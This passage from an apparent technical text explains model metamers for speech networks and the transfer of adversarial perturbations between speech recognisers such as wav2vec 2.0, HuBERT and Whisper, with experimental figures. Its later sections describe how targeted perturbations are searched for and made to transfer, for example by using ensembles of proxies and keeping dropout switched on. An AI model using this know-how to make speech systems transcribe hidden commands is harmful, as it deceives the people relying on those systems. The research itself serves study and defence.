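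Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features recur when they train the autoencoder again from a different random start. For HuBERT, this was true in the last layer, where 3,164 of the 6,144 features recurred, but only 419 recurred in the first layer. A sound synthesised for an early feature might therefore reflect one run of the autoencoder more than the speech network. They also had to remove about 1,150 features to stop a classifier from recognising the spoken letter "A", so the sound synthesised for any one of them could show only a small part of how the network represents the letter.

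## Synthesising sounds that match the activity of an inner layer

Researchers can study a whole layer, instead of a single unit or feature, by starting from noise and adjusting it until the layer's activations nearly match those for a recording of, say, the word "million". If the result still sounds like noise to a listener, the layer must have discarded something that people use to recognise the word.

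Such a sound is called a model metamer, a term that comes from the study of colour. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, and such matches gave early evidence that human colour vision relies on three kinds of receptor. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to speech and image networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) followed with more listeners and a wider set of controls.

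### The search for a match

Let A be the list of activations that a recording produces at the chosen layer, and A′ the list for the synthesised sound. The search changes the sound to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. At 0.1, the mismatch is a tenth the size of the original activations, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels at that layer. The network's weights stay fixed, as in activation maximisation, but the search aims for the activations of a real recording instead of the highest possible ones. In the 2023 study it ran for 24,000 steps, and the largest permitted step halved after every 3,000. The main experiments used no generator or other constraint to make the sounds speech-like.

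In the toy layer, the recording (2, 1, 3) produces the activations h1 = 3 and h2 = 4. A search from (0, 0, 0) starts with a loss of 1 and ends at about (0.67, 2.33, 1.67), which gives the same two activations. A search from (1, 0, 0) ends at (1, 2, 2), which also matches them exactly. The gradient has no component along (1, −1, 1), the direction that the layer discards, so the search leaves the starting point's component in that direction unchanged.

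In a real network the gradient changes direction during the search, and the search itself can add noise. Feather and colleagues started their 2023 searches from white noise with a standard deviation of 10^−7. That is 20,000 times smaller than the change per reading they allowed when they perturbed waveforms in another experiment. Metamers of late layers still sounded like noise, so very little of what listeners heard can have come from the starting noise.

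The search also needed a small change to the gradient, because many layers end with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit's input is −2, its output and slope are both 0, so the gradient provides no direction for raising the output, even when it should be 3 to match the recording. The researchers set the slope to 1 at the matched layer when computing the gradient. The layer still computed its activations in the same way, but the matches at some layers became much closer.

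### Why a match carries forward

When each layer takes its input only from the layer before it, two sounds that produce identical activations at the fifth layer also produce identical activations at every later layer and in the output. They can still differ at earlier layers, because different activations at the fourth layer can produce the same ones at the fifth. In the toy example, the different inputs (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 2) produce the same h1, h2 and output. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so sounds that match at one layer could still differ at later ones. In these networks, Feather and colleagues matched activations only at points where all the paths come together.

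A synthesised sound matches the recording's activity only approximately, and adversarial perturbations show that a network can turn a small difference into a different answer. Feather and colleagues therefore accepted a metamer only if it met two criteria. At the matched layer, it had to resemble the recording more closely than the training sounds in a million random pairs resembled each other, on two measures of correlation and on the signal-to-noise ratio. The network also had to recognise the same word in the metamer as in the recording.

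The comparison with random pairs matters because some layers respond similarly to almost any sound, so a correlation that indicates a close match at one layer may be common between unrelated sounds at another. In 2019, Feather and colleagues found this comparison crucial for an untrained network, where a fixed threshold could have accepted sounds that matched no better than chance.

### Naming the word

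Feather and colleagues asked listeners to name the word in each metamer. Experiments with colour use a stricter test, in which people judge whether two lights look the same. That test would be too strict for sound, because a network trained only to name words may ignore the speaker's voice, and a listener would notice at once that the voice had changed. If the network discarded only what people don't need to recognise words, a metamer of "million" could sound very odd and listeners would still hear "million". A metamer whose word they couldn't name would fail the stricter test too, since they could easily tell it from the recording.

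The basic network in the 2019 experiment had five convolutional layers and had learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Its input was a cochleagram, which is like a spectrogram but with frequency bands modelled on the inner ear. Sixteen listeners heard metamers, sounds synthesised to match the activity that a real recording produced in one layer, and chose the word they heard from a list of 587. They recognised metamers of the early layers but not those of the deep ones.

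Feather and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was aliasing, which occurs when a network keeps only some of a series of numbers without smoothing them first. Suppose a layer receives 1, −1, 1, −1 and keeps every second value. The result is 1, 1, the same as for a steady input of 1. Later layers then cannot distinguish a rapid alternation from a constant value, although a listener might hear the difference clearly. Averaging each value with its neighbours first, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, turns the alternation into 0 and leaves the steady value at 1, so later layers can distinguish the two.

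They rebuilt the network to smooth in this way at every step that reduced the number of values. The new network's metamers were easier to recognise, but those of the deepest layers were still unrecognisable. Aliasing therefore accounted for some of the invariances that listeners did not share, and removing it required no knowledge of speech.

Metamers from an untrained copy of the rebuilt network, with random weights, remained recognisable where those from the trained networks did not. The smoothed layers themselves therefore preserved enough of the sound for people to understand it, and training caused the further loss. The comparison also shows a limit of the test, because a network that cannot recognise any word can pass it. A layer that copied its input would pass perfectly, since only the original recording would produce matching activity.

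### Two networks and 793 words

The 2023 study tested two networks that took cochleagrams as input and identified words from a set of 793. CochCNN9 was a convolutional network with nine stages, and CochResNet50 was a 50-layer network with skip connections. In each experiment, 20 listeners heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, with the list of allowed words appearing as they typed. Random guesses would have been right about 0.13 per cent of the time. The 400 clips all had different words, and each person heard only one version of each clip, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having heard the original.

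For both networks, listeners' recognition of the metamers fell steeply from the early layers to the late ones, while the networks recognised the metamers as well as the original recordings. The networks' success was guaranteed because Feather and colleagues excluded any metamer to which the network gave a different word, so the finding is that the listeners failed. They also selected listeners who did well on a practice test that included metamers, which should, if anything, have made the failure less severe.

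Metamer results are easier to interpret when the model was built by hand. Feather and colleagues synthesised metamers for a classical model of hearing that applies a bank of filters to the cochleagram and then averages the strength of each filter's response over the whole clip. Listeners fully recognised metamers of the first two stages but not those of the averages, because an average does not record when each pattern occurred, and speech depends on the order of its sounds. The brain may still compute such averages, and Feather and colleagues point to considerable evidence that people use them for other kinds of listening. A failed metamer test therefore shows only that a representation is not enough to explain how people recognise words.

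Nobody knows what the late layers of the trained networks discard. The networks' metamers show the layer at which people can no longer recognise the words, but when a metamer sounds like noise, it is hard to tell which cue is missing.

### Is the search to blame?

A poor match could make the metamers unrecognisable even if the layer had kept everything people need. The evidence is against this explanation for the auditory networks. Feather and colleagues compared the activations of metamers and recordings for 127 combinations of network and layer. At the network's final layer, the average rank correlation exceeded 0.99 in every case. Variation in the quality of the match predicted recognition weakly or not at all. A correlation of 0.99 still leaves some mismatch, which could contain a cue that people use, but the network named the right word without that cue.

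Several other controls used only images. In one, the researchers made metamers of an image network with two optimisation methods. The two sets looked different, but the ten people who viewed them recognised both about equally poorly. Metamers made from four noise starting points also resembled noise, although the researchers present these only as examples. When people misidentified metamers of late layers, their mistakes had no consistent pattern, which rules out a shared confusion, such as mistaking cats for dogs. It is reasonable to expect similar results for sound, but a waveform is a different kind of input, and the searches through the auditory networks may have had their own difficulties.

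A more basic objection is that a search may return a strange sound when a natural one would match equally well. In image research, a common remedy is a smoothness prior, which penalises large differences between neighbouring values. In the toy layer, among all inputs that give h1 = 3 and h2 = 4, the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between neighbours is (1.25, 1.75, 2.25). This steady rise looks far more orderly than (7, −4, 8), but both inputs produce the same activity in the layer. The prior changes which match the search returns without changing the layer's invariances.

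Feather and colleagues tried such a prior on AlexNet, an image network. It made the metamers more recognisable, but always far less recognisable than natural images. It also made matching harder. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 first-layer metamers met the criteria, so the researchers had to adjust the penalty for each layer. They did not repeat this for sound, where they considered it unclear what penalty to use. A penalty on abrupt changes, for example, would also suppress the burst of a "t".

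### Training on adversarial perturbations

If the late layers discard cues that people need, a different way of training might preserve them. Feather and colleagues tried adversarial training. At each step, a search finds a small perturbation that pushes the network away from the correct word, and the network is trained to give the correct word anyway. This makes the network less sensitive to changes that people hardly notice, but it was not guaranteed to reduce the opposite fault, in which the network does not respond to changes that matter to people.

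As a control, they trained other networks with perturbations of the same size in random directions. Any benefit from noisy or more varied training data should appear in these networks too. The table gives the results for listeners' recognition of metamers as partial eta squared, the share of variation due to the type of training after excluding variation from other identified sources. It measures how clearly a difference stands out, not how many more words people recognised.

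| Network | Perturbed input | Limit on the perturbation | Compared with ordinary training | Compared with random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CochCNN9 | waveform | ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| CochCNN9 | waveform | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| CochResNet50 | waveform | ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.5 | 0.34 | no control |
| CochResNet50 | waveform | ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.31 |
| CochResNet50 | waveform | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
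| CochCNN9 | cochleagram | ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.5 | 0.90 | no control |
| CochCNN9 | cochleagram | ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CochResNet50 | cochleagram | ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.5 | 0.84 | no control |
| CochResNet50 | cochleagram | ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Adversarial training with perturbed waveforms made metamers more recognisable in four of the five networks. The benefit was much clearer for CochCNN9 than for CochResNet50, and one version of CochResNet50 produced metamers no more recognisable than those of the ordinary network (p = 0.59). They were still more recognisable than those of the matching random control (p = 0.0097), probably because the random perturbations had made recognition slightly worse. Comparing this version with the random control alone would have wrongly suggested that adversarial training helped.

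All four networks gave more recognisable metamers when trained with perturbed cochleagrams than with ordinary training, and both random controls were much less effective. Recognition was also better than with perturbed waveforms, most clearly for CochResNet50, which had gained least from them. The reason is uncertain, because a limit of 1 on a cochleagram is not the same strength as a limit of 1 on a waveform, so both the place and the strength of the perturbation changed. Because the bands of a cochleagram overlap, some of the perturbed versions could not have come from any actual sound, but training on them apparently still helped the network to preserve what listeners need.

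Many metamers of late layers remained unrecognisable even after the best training. On images, adversarial training helped more than the smoothness prior did, so its benefit is not just smoother results. Feather and colleagues made that comparison for AlexNet but not for either auditory network.

### Invariances that belong to one network

To test whether some invariances are unavoidable for any system that recognises words, Feather and colleagues played each auditory network's metamers to the other sixteen. If the task required discarding the missing cues, the other networks would have discarded them too and still recognised the word. They usually did not recognise metamers of the late layers, so much of what each network discards is specific to that network. Across 144 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that other networks recognised well were also the ones that people recognised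 well.

Metamers of adversarially trained networks were easier for the other networks to recognise. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the model-specific invariances. The choice of networks could have contributed to this result, because all seventeen were versions of CochCNN9 or CochResNet50 and nine had undergone adversarial training. An average over the group therefore partly measures how much adversarially trained networks resemble one another. Human listeners also found these metamers easier to recognise, and that result does not depend on the choice of comparison networks. CochResNet50's metamers also transferred better than those of a comparable image network, perhaps because all the auditory networks received the same kind of cochleagram.

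*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) synthesises images that match the activity of late layers in several networks at once. With suitable optimisation, these images can look natural and recognisable, whereas metamers of late layers in single networks remain unrecognisable.

This is good evidence that the networks discard different things, because a second network with the same invariances would add nothing to the match. It is weaker evidence that what the networks have in common resembles human perception, because each extra network narrows the choice of inputs, and with enough of them the search has to return something close to the original. If a second toy network computes x1 + x3, the recording (2, 1, 3) gives 5, and only that recording gives h1 = 3, h2 = 4 and a sum of 5.

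People might also have invariances peculiar to each individual. Researchers cannot run the same search on a brain, because it requires access to every activation and connection. *MAME*, a method for exploring metamers in vision, instead uses people's feedback about what they perceive. Feather and colleagues argue that individual invariances are not inevitable in a recognition system, since changes to training and aliasing reduced them. Their evidence comes from networks, so it does not show how much two listeners differ.

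### Perturbations, metamers and brain responses

Across the seventeen auditory networks, those that better withstood small perturbations tended to have more recognisable metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without it. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, there was no obvious relationship. A larger test with 25 adversarially trained image networks gave a non-significant correlation of 0.31. Something in the training procedure makes metamers more recognisable, but it does not seem to be the resistance to perturbations itself.

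The two tests concern different sets of sounds. A network resists perturbations if it assigns the same word to every sound that people cannot distinguish from the recording. Its metamers are recognisable if people hear the recorded word in every sound that the network cannot distinguish from the recording. Either condition can hold without the other, just as the toy layer can be invariant to some changes and highly sensitive to others. In image recognition, for example, two modified AlexNets were about equally resistant to standard perturbations, but the one with reduced aliasing had much more recognisable metamers.

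Predicting brain activity is another common way to compare networks with people. Feather and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow, from eight people who had listened to 165 natural sounds. They predicted the response at each point in the auditory cortex from a weighted sum of a network's time-averaged activations. A network's prediction accuracy was unrelated to how recognisable its metamers were (a correlation of −0.06). In the region that responds selectively to speech, the correlation was 0.58, with p = 0.08 after correction for testing several regions. Seventeen networks are too few to tell whether that relationship is real.

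A network can predict brain responses to natural sounds and still have very different invariances from people. If two properties always occur together in the 165 sounds, a network that responds to one predicts the brain as well as a network that responds to the other. A metamer can separate the two, because the search can keep the property the network uses and drop the one people use. Averaging over time also removes some of the detail that matters for recognising words.

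### From metamers to ordinary speech

An unrecognisable metamer shows that the network treats two sounds as equivalent when people do not, but it does not show how often this affects the recognition of natural speech. For example, the toy layer cannot distinguish (2, 1, 3) from (7, −4, 8), but if its ordinary inputs never vary along (1, −1, 1), it will never receive the second.

Discarding the cue would cause a mistake if two ordinary recordings of different words produced the same activations, because the network would then get at least one of them wrong. Its errors on ordinary speech include all such cases, but also errors with other causes. To find out how many errors are due to invariance, researchers could take recordings that the network misrecognises and look for recordings of other words with nearly the same activations. Neither study reports such a search.

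The proportion of metamers that listeners recognise cannot replace this measurement because, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge, their search may not sample evenly from all the sounds that match a layer. If it tends to find noisy ones, listeners could recognise few of the metamers even when many other matching sounds would be understandable. One unrecognisable metamer shows that the invariance exists, but comparing its severity in two networks requires the search to sample both in a similar way.

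People may also achieve invariant recognition without discarding much information. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain could represent the word and the speaker's voice along separate directions, so that a listener could recognise a word in any voice and still identify the speaker. Most of the networks they tested had been trained for a single task, which did not require them to retain the voice. Training a network for several tasks at once might lead it to retain more, and the 2019 study found that the training task affected how recognisable the metamers were.

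### Networks that transcribe sentences

The networks in both listening experiments gave a single word for each clip. In 2019, Feather and colleagues also synthesised a few metamers for DeepSpeech but left them out of the experiment. They report that all of these metamers sounded unnatural, and attribute this to DeepSpeech's cepstral input. An unnatural sound can still be intelligible, so the examples do not show what DeepSpeech's layers discard about words.

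*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies metamers to networks that process graphs, meaning sets of points and the links between them. No study published since 2023 appears to have tested whether people understand metamers of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 or another network that transcribes sentences, though one may exist. Park optimised noise-like sounds for Whisper, but they matched only a chosen transcript, which many different inner activations could produce.

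*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022) examined invariances in transcribing networks by a different method. The experimenters cut speech into segments, altered them, joined them again, and measured the word error rate of convolutional, recurrent and transformer models. They chose alterations for which human performance at different segment lengths was already known. This tests whether a network shares an invariance that people have, whereas a metamer can reveal one that people lack, including one that no experimenter would have thought to test.

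The results for word classifiers may not apply to transcription networks. Once a classifier has identified the word in the middle of a clip, it can discard the timing of the sounds and most of the neighbouring words. A transcription network has to keep enough information to output every word in order, so its late layers may give more recognisable metamers.

Self-supervised pretraining adds further uncertainty. Feather and colleagues found that self-supervised image networks had unrecognisable metamers at late layers, much like networks trained on labels. But the training of those networks directly rewarded invariance, because they had to produce similar activations for different crops and colourings of the same picture. The pretraining of wav2vec 2.0 uses distractors from the same recording, so it instead rewards keeping details that distinguish one moment from the next, though these are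 not necessarily the details that people use.

Whisper would be convenient for the missing experiment. Its decoder receives the sound only through the encoder's final activations, so two sounds that produced identical activations there would get the same transcript, given the same prompt and decoding method. Listeners could transcribe metamers made from each encoder layer, and their word error rates would show where intelligibility was lost.

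## What it means when a perturbation fools a second network

Networks mostly fail to recognise one another's metamers, so much of what a late layer discards is specific to its network. Sensitivity to small changes might be just as specific. To test this, researchers find an adversarial perturbation using one network, the proxy, and then play the altered recording to a second network that wasn't used to find it. If the second network also makes the intended error, the perturbation transfers.

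If a targeted perturbation transfers, the two networks probably respond to the same features of the sound. The perturbation was found by searching for a change that makes the proxy output a particular sentence, and there are so many possible sentences that a second network would hardly ever output the same one by chance. Untargeted transfer is weaker evidence, because a transcript can go wrong in many ways and one perturbation may disrupt two networks for different reasons. The argument also requires that listeners can't hear the target sentence, since a loud recording of someone speaking it would work on any network that recognises speech.

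### Shared regularities or accidents of training

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues from work on images that perturbations exploit real regularities in the training data. Some patterns predict the correct label but are too faint for people to notice, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Any network trained on similar data can learn these patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them should fool a second network too. In one test, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on perturbed images, each labelled with the class its perturbation was meant to produce instead of what the image showed. The classifier could still recognise ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

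The rival view is that perturbations exploit accidents of one trained network, such as random starting weights that training never corrected. To see the difference, suppose another input to the toy layer, x5, is 0.02 in every "yes" recording and −0.02 in every "no" recording. Since x5 predicts the answer, training can give it a large positive weight in any network. The earlier input x4 is always zero in ordinary recordings, so training on them does not correct its weight, which might be −50 in one network and 30 in another. Lowering x5 by 0.04 turns the "yes" pattern into the "no" pattern and lowers the score in both networks. Raising x4 by 0.02 lowers the score by 1 in the first network but raises it by 0.6 in the second, so a perturbation that relies on x4 does not transfer.

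A search follows whatever reduces the loss fastest, and one perturbation can exploit both regularities that the two networks share and quirks of the proxy network. If the quirks make the target easier to reach, the perturbation may rely on them and fail on the second network, even if that network has learned all the same regularities.

### Little transfer between networks trained alike

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer encoder-decoder transformer, which is unsurprising given how much the two networks differ. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to explain a more surprising result from their group's earlier work, in which targeted perturbations almost never transferred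 between recurrent CTC models of the Deep Speech 2 type, even when the models shared an architecture, training data, settings and random seed. Such networks may still have ended up different because training on parallel hardware is rarely exactly repeatable.

They first removed and replaced parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0 per cent whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 weights. It had the same stages as DeepSpeech: cepstral coefficients, a recurrent layer, and a character for every frame. They trained five copies with identical settings, searched for perturbations on each one, and played the results to the other four. Every recording was one that all five copies had recognised correctly, and every perturbation had convinced its proxy with a confidence above 0.99. On average, 42 per cent of the perturbations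 produced the target digit in another copy. Changing one part at a time and retraining gave these rates:

| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| none | 42% |
| handwritten digits, flattened into a row of pixels, instead of sound | 19% |
| trainable layers instead of cepstral coefficients | 60% |
| a convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| one label per clip instead of a character per frame | 99% |
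| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

The figure for four digits is close to what we would expect if each digit transferred independently. At 42 per cent per digit, all four would transfer in 0.42⁴, or about 3 per cent, of cases. For a sentence of ten words, the same calculation gives about 1 in 6,000. Two recognisers could therefore share enough for single words to transfer often, while an experimenter who counted only complete sentences would find almost no transfer.

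The number of words has a similar effect. If a perturbation only made the second network choose a wrong word at random, the network would choose the target word one time in 8 with nine words and one time in 29 with thirty. This difference may account for some of the fall from 42 to 19 per cent.

The rise in transfer to 99 per cent is harder to explain if poor transfer means that networks have learned different features. The digits and recordings were the same, and only the form of the output had changed. Abdullah and colleagues point out that a second network has to give the right character at frame after frame, so a few mistakes can spoil the word. Retraining with a new output could also have changed what the networks learned. The search penalised a perturbation's energy but set no upper limit on it, so some transferred perturbations may have been clearly audible.

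Abdullah and colleagues conclude that existing searches are unlikely to produce targeted transfer between full-sized recognisers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, had already disputed the finding that prompted Abdullah's work. They report targeted transfer from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft recogniser, and suggest that earlier perturbations failed because they contained only weak features of the target phrase. That may be right, but strengthening those features also makes people more likely to hear the phrase. Without a listening test, the transfer could mean that both networks recognised audible speech, not that they share a sensitivity people lack.

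### Transfer between self-supervised networks

Olivier and colleagues did obtain targeted transfer with quiet perturbations, on networks with self-supervised pretraining. They used the usual search objective but took several steps to keep the perturbation from fitting a single network too closely:

- The limit on the largest reading stayed fixed, instead of shrinking after each success.
- The search minimised the summed losses of two proxies, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.
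- Both proxies kept dropout switched on. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at every step, typically a tenth, so that the perturbation can't depend on any one unit.
- Out of 10,000 steps, the researchers kept the perturbation with the lowest loss on a third network, Data2Vec.

The attack altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds at 30 decibels. The targets were real sentences from another part of LibriSpeech, matched to the recordings by length. Targeted success was one minus the word error rate against the target, so a score of 50 per cent means roughly half the words matched the target, not that half the transcripts did.

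| Networks | Number | Targeted success | Word error rate against the actual speech, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| used in the search | 3 | 63–88% | 100% |
| pretrained on LibriSpeech or Libri-Light (both audiobooks) | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| pretrained wholly or partly on other recordings | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| no self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

With louder perturbations, at 22 decibels, targeted success rose from 81 to 96 per cent on the largest HuBERT network but fell to between 1 and 4 per cent on the four networks without pretraining.

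Those four networks still got most words wrong, whereas random noise of the same energy would probably have caused few errors. The perturbations therefore changed something these networks were sensitive to, but did not make them output the target text.

Some of the pretrained networks' success also came from a separate language model, which Olivier and colleagues used in decoding where one was available. It could turn a near miss into the correct English words of the target. Without it, success on the six networks in the second row ranged from 40 to 64 per cent. That is still substantial transfer, but the 9 to 17 points the language model added are not evidence of shared acoustic features.

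The pretraining recordings do not fully account for the pattern either. WavLM, one of the two networks in the third row, was pretrained on Libri-Light and other collections, yet it reached only 21.7 per cent. Its pretraining also included removing noise, which may have made it less sensitive to perturbations.

### Is pretraining the cause?

The networks in the table differ in much more than pretraining, so Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining, using one proxy at a time and 1,000 steps. They scored success by matching characters because the weaker searches seldom produced whole words. Two unrelated sentences score about 15 to 20 per cent on this measure, so only higher scores suggest transfer.

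Perturbations made on a large network pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio scored between 37 and 45 per cent on other pretrained versions, but only about 7 per cent on two versions trained from scratch. In the reverse direction, scores were 2 to 4 per cent. Even between the two versions trained from scratch, scores were only 19 and 23 per cent, although a direct search on either one succeeded almost perfectly.

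Accuracy was a possible confounder, because the networks trained from scratch had word error rates of 9.1 and 11.3 per cent on ordinary speech, several times those of most pretrained networks. To control for this, the researchers included a small pretrained network whose training included only ten hours of transcribed speech and whose error rate was 11.1 per cent. Perturbations from the same large proxy scored 43 per cent on this network and 7 per cent on the network of the same size trained from scratch. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because it was almost equal in the two networks. This is the best evidence that pretraining itself promotes transfer, at least within this architecture.

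Olivier and colleagues propose an explanation that builds on Ilyas and colleagues' hypothesis. Speech contains many redundant cues. A network that learns only from transcripts can stop learning new cues once it has enough of them, and two networks may learn different ones. Pretraining a network to predict hidden parts of the sound makes nearly every cue useful, so pretrained networks should have more features in common.

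They add that an exact target requires more overlap than a loose one, because the perturbation has to influence more features. Two small experiments support this. Image perturbations aimed at a single class transferred more than 30 per cent of the time. When the search also had to fix the order of the next most probable classes, transfer dropped towards the chance level of 10 per cent, although success on the proxy stayed above 95 per cent. For speech, they trained five CTC networks that differed only in their random seeds and searched for perturbations that only added "But" to the start of the correct transcript. These transferred 18 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0 per cent for complete sentences in earlier work by Abdullah's group. Random noise of the same energy would have been a useful control, because "but" is a common first word and might sometimes appear whenever the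 opening of a recording is disturbed.

Both results also fit the simpler calculation for the four digits. The second network has more chances to deviate from a longer or more detailed target, even if the overlap in features is the same. Olivier and colleagues measured transfer, not the features themselves, and they call their explanation a hypothesis that would be difficult to verify directly.

### From CTC models to Whisper

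Xie and colleagues tested whether perturbations made on the self-supervised networks in these experiments, which take the raw waveform and produce CTC outputs, also work on Whisper. When they trained their generator against wav2vec 2.0, its untargeted three-second perturbations raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2 per cent to as much as 19 per cent, and to an average of 11.3 per cent over twelve combinations of timing. A single perturbation used for every recording still raised HuBERT's rate to 8.5 per cent on average, so at least part of the shared sensitivity does not depend on the words spoken.

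Whisper small was almost unaffected. Across four kinds of perturbation, its word error rate was between 4.1 and 5.3 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent on unaltered speech. Within the altered three seconds, the median error rate was zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because Whisper's decoder can use neighbouring words to override a damaged sound, its spectrogram input differs too much from a waveform for the perturbations to carry over, and its encoder can draw on the clean speech on either side. They conclude that perturbations do not transfer between CTC models and encoder-decoder models.

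Whisper also had no self-supervised pretraining, unlike the other two networks. The experiment changes all of these factors together, so it cannot separate their effects. Whisper small is still sensitive to some perturbations, since those found by searching directly on it cause many errors at far lower energies.

The four networks without pretraining in the study by Olivier and colleagues provide some evidence against a strict boundary. One of them, Speech2Text, is an encoder-decoder model that works from a spectrogram, as Whisper does, yet perturbations made on CTC models gave it a word error rate of 63 per cent. Those perturbations covered the whole recording and came from 10,000 steps of search. Xie and colleagues used a generator that made their perturbations in one pass, and they left the surrounding speech clean. The two results may therefore differ because of the perturbations as much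 as the networks.

*Omnilingual ASR* describes two recognisers that could provide a cleaner test, because they start from the same kind of pretrained encoder but have different outputs. If perturbations made on the CTC version failed on the version with a decoder, the decoder would be the most likely reason. If they fooled both versions, Whisper's resistance would more likely come from its input or its training.

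### Copies of the same network

Perturbations transfer very well from a network to fine-tuned versions of it. In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues reported fine-tuning four public recognisers, including two Whisper models, on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic speech. Untargeted perturbations made using the public versions raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent.

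More fine-tuning hardly helped. The researchers trained Whisper medium and a wav2vec 2.0 network on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the error rate under perturbation fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary speech steadily improved. Nafez and colleagues take this to mean that the vulnerability is fundamental rather than the result of too little data.

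Fooling a fine-tuned copy of the network is much weaker evidence about whether a perturbation exploits regularities or accidents. The copy starts with all the weights of the original, so it inherits both. In the toy layer, if x4 is also zero in every new recording, fine-tuning will leave its weight at −50 no matter how many hours of speech the network is trained on. The perturbation will still work, even though x4 has never carried any information about speech.

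Shared pretrained weights also made a large difference in Olivier and colleagues' experiments. Perturbations made on a network fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed speech scored 53 per cent on a network fine-tuned for longer from the same pretrained weights. They scored 8 per cent on a larger network pretrained separately on the same recordings. Olivier and colleagues therefore do not count success between networks that share pretrained weights as transfer. Transfer can show that the data led two networks to the same features only if they were trained from separate starting points.

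### What transfer depends on besides shared features

The linear approximation that Nafez and colleagues use in their analysis shows why transfer is an imperfect measure of what networks share. Suppose an untargeted perturbation follows the gradient of the proxy's loss and has length r. The loss of the second network then changes by about

r · ‖∇L₂‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇L₂‖ is the length of the second network's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The effect depends on how sensitive the second network is overall as well as on how well the gradients align. If the gradients are equally long and cos θ is 0.1, the perturbation has to be ten times as large, or 20 decibels louder, to affect the second network as much as the proxy. A test at one quiet level could miss the common direction entirely. For targeted perturbations, which travel further from the recording, the approximation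 is less reliable.

Whether a perturbation transfers depends partly on how it was found, even when the networks stay the same. Olivier and colleagues repeated one search with the proxy's dropout switched off. The proxy's loss fell faster than it had with dropout, but the loss of a second pretrained network stayed much higher, and they report that leaving out dropout eliminates all transferability. Neither network changed between the searches, so a difference between their features cannot explain why transfer failed only without dropout. The plotted comparison follows only one recording, but one such case is enough to show that a lack of transfer does not prove that features differ. Dropout was not sufficient for transfer, since networks trained from scratch resisted targeted transfer even when the search used it.

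Transfer can also be far stronger in one direction than in the other. Olivier and colleagues compared two large wav2vec 2.0 networks, one pretrained on Libri-Light and the other on Common Voice. Perturbations made on the first scored 57 per cent on the second, but those made on the second scored only 9 per cent on the first. The number of features two networks share is the same whichever one is the proxy, so transfer can't simply measure that number.

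Such a gap could arise if one network uses more features than the other. For example, if the first uses 100 features and the second uses only ten of them, a perturbation that alters all 100 also alters those ten. A perturbation made on the second network needs to alter only the ten, and the other 90 will still indicate the original word to the first. This would fit the idea that more pretraining data leads to a wider range of features, but a difference in how easily each network yields usable gradients would explain the gap equally well.

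Xie and colleagues also found that wav2vec 2.0 was a better proxy than HuBERT. Perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate to 11.3 per cent on average, while those made on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to 8.4 per cent. Xie and colleagues suspect that the pretraining of wav2vec 2.0 produces features whose weaknesses are more widely shared. Olivier and colleagues found the opposite with what appear to be the same two public networks. In their targeted searches, perturbations made on HuBERT scored 72 per cent on wav2vec 2.0, and those made on wav2vec 2.0 scored 49 per cent on HuBERT. If the pretraining tasks alone determined which proxy was better, both experiments should have favoured the same one, so the result must depend at least partly on how the researchers searched, or on whether they aimed for a particular sentence.

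## Tracing an altered sound through the layers

A transcript can show that changing a sound affected the network's output, but not where in the network the change took effect. To trace the effect, an experimenter can run the original recording and a perturbed copy through the network and subtract one set of activations from the other, frame by frame and layer by layer. The frames line up because adding a perturbation changes neither the length of the recording nor the timing of the speech.

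### Comparing the two runs

For a recording x and an altered copy x′, the relative change at layer l is

d_l = ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖,

where h_l is the list of activations in that layer. For a whole layer, d_l measures how much the alteration changed it. For one frame at a time, it also shows how far the change spread beyond the altered moment.

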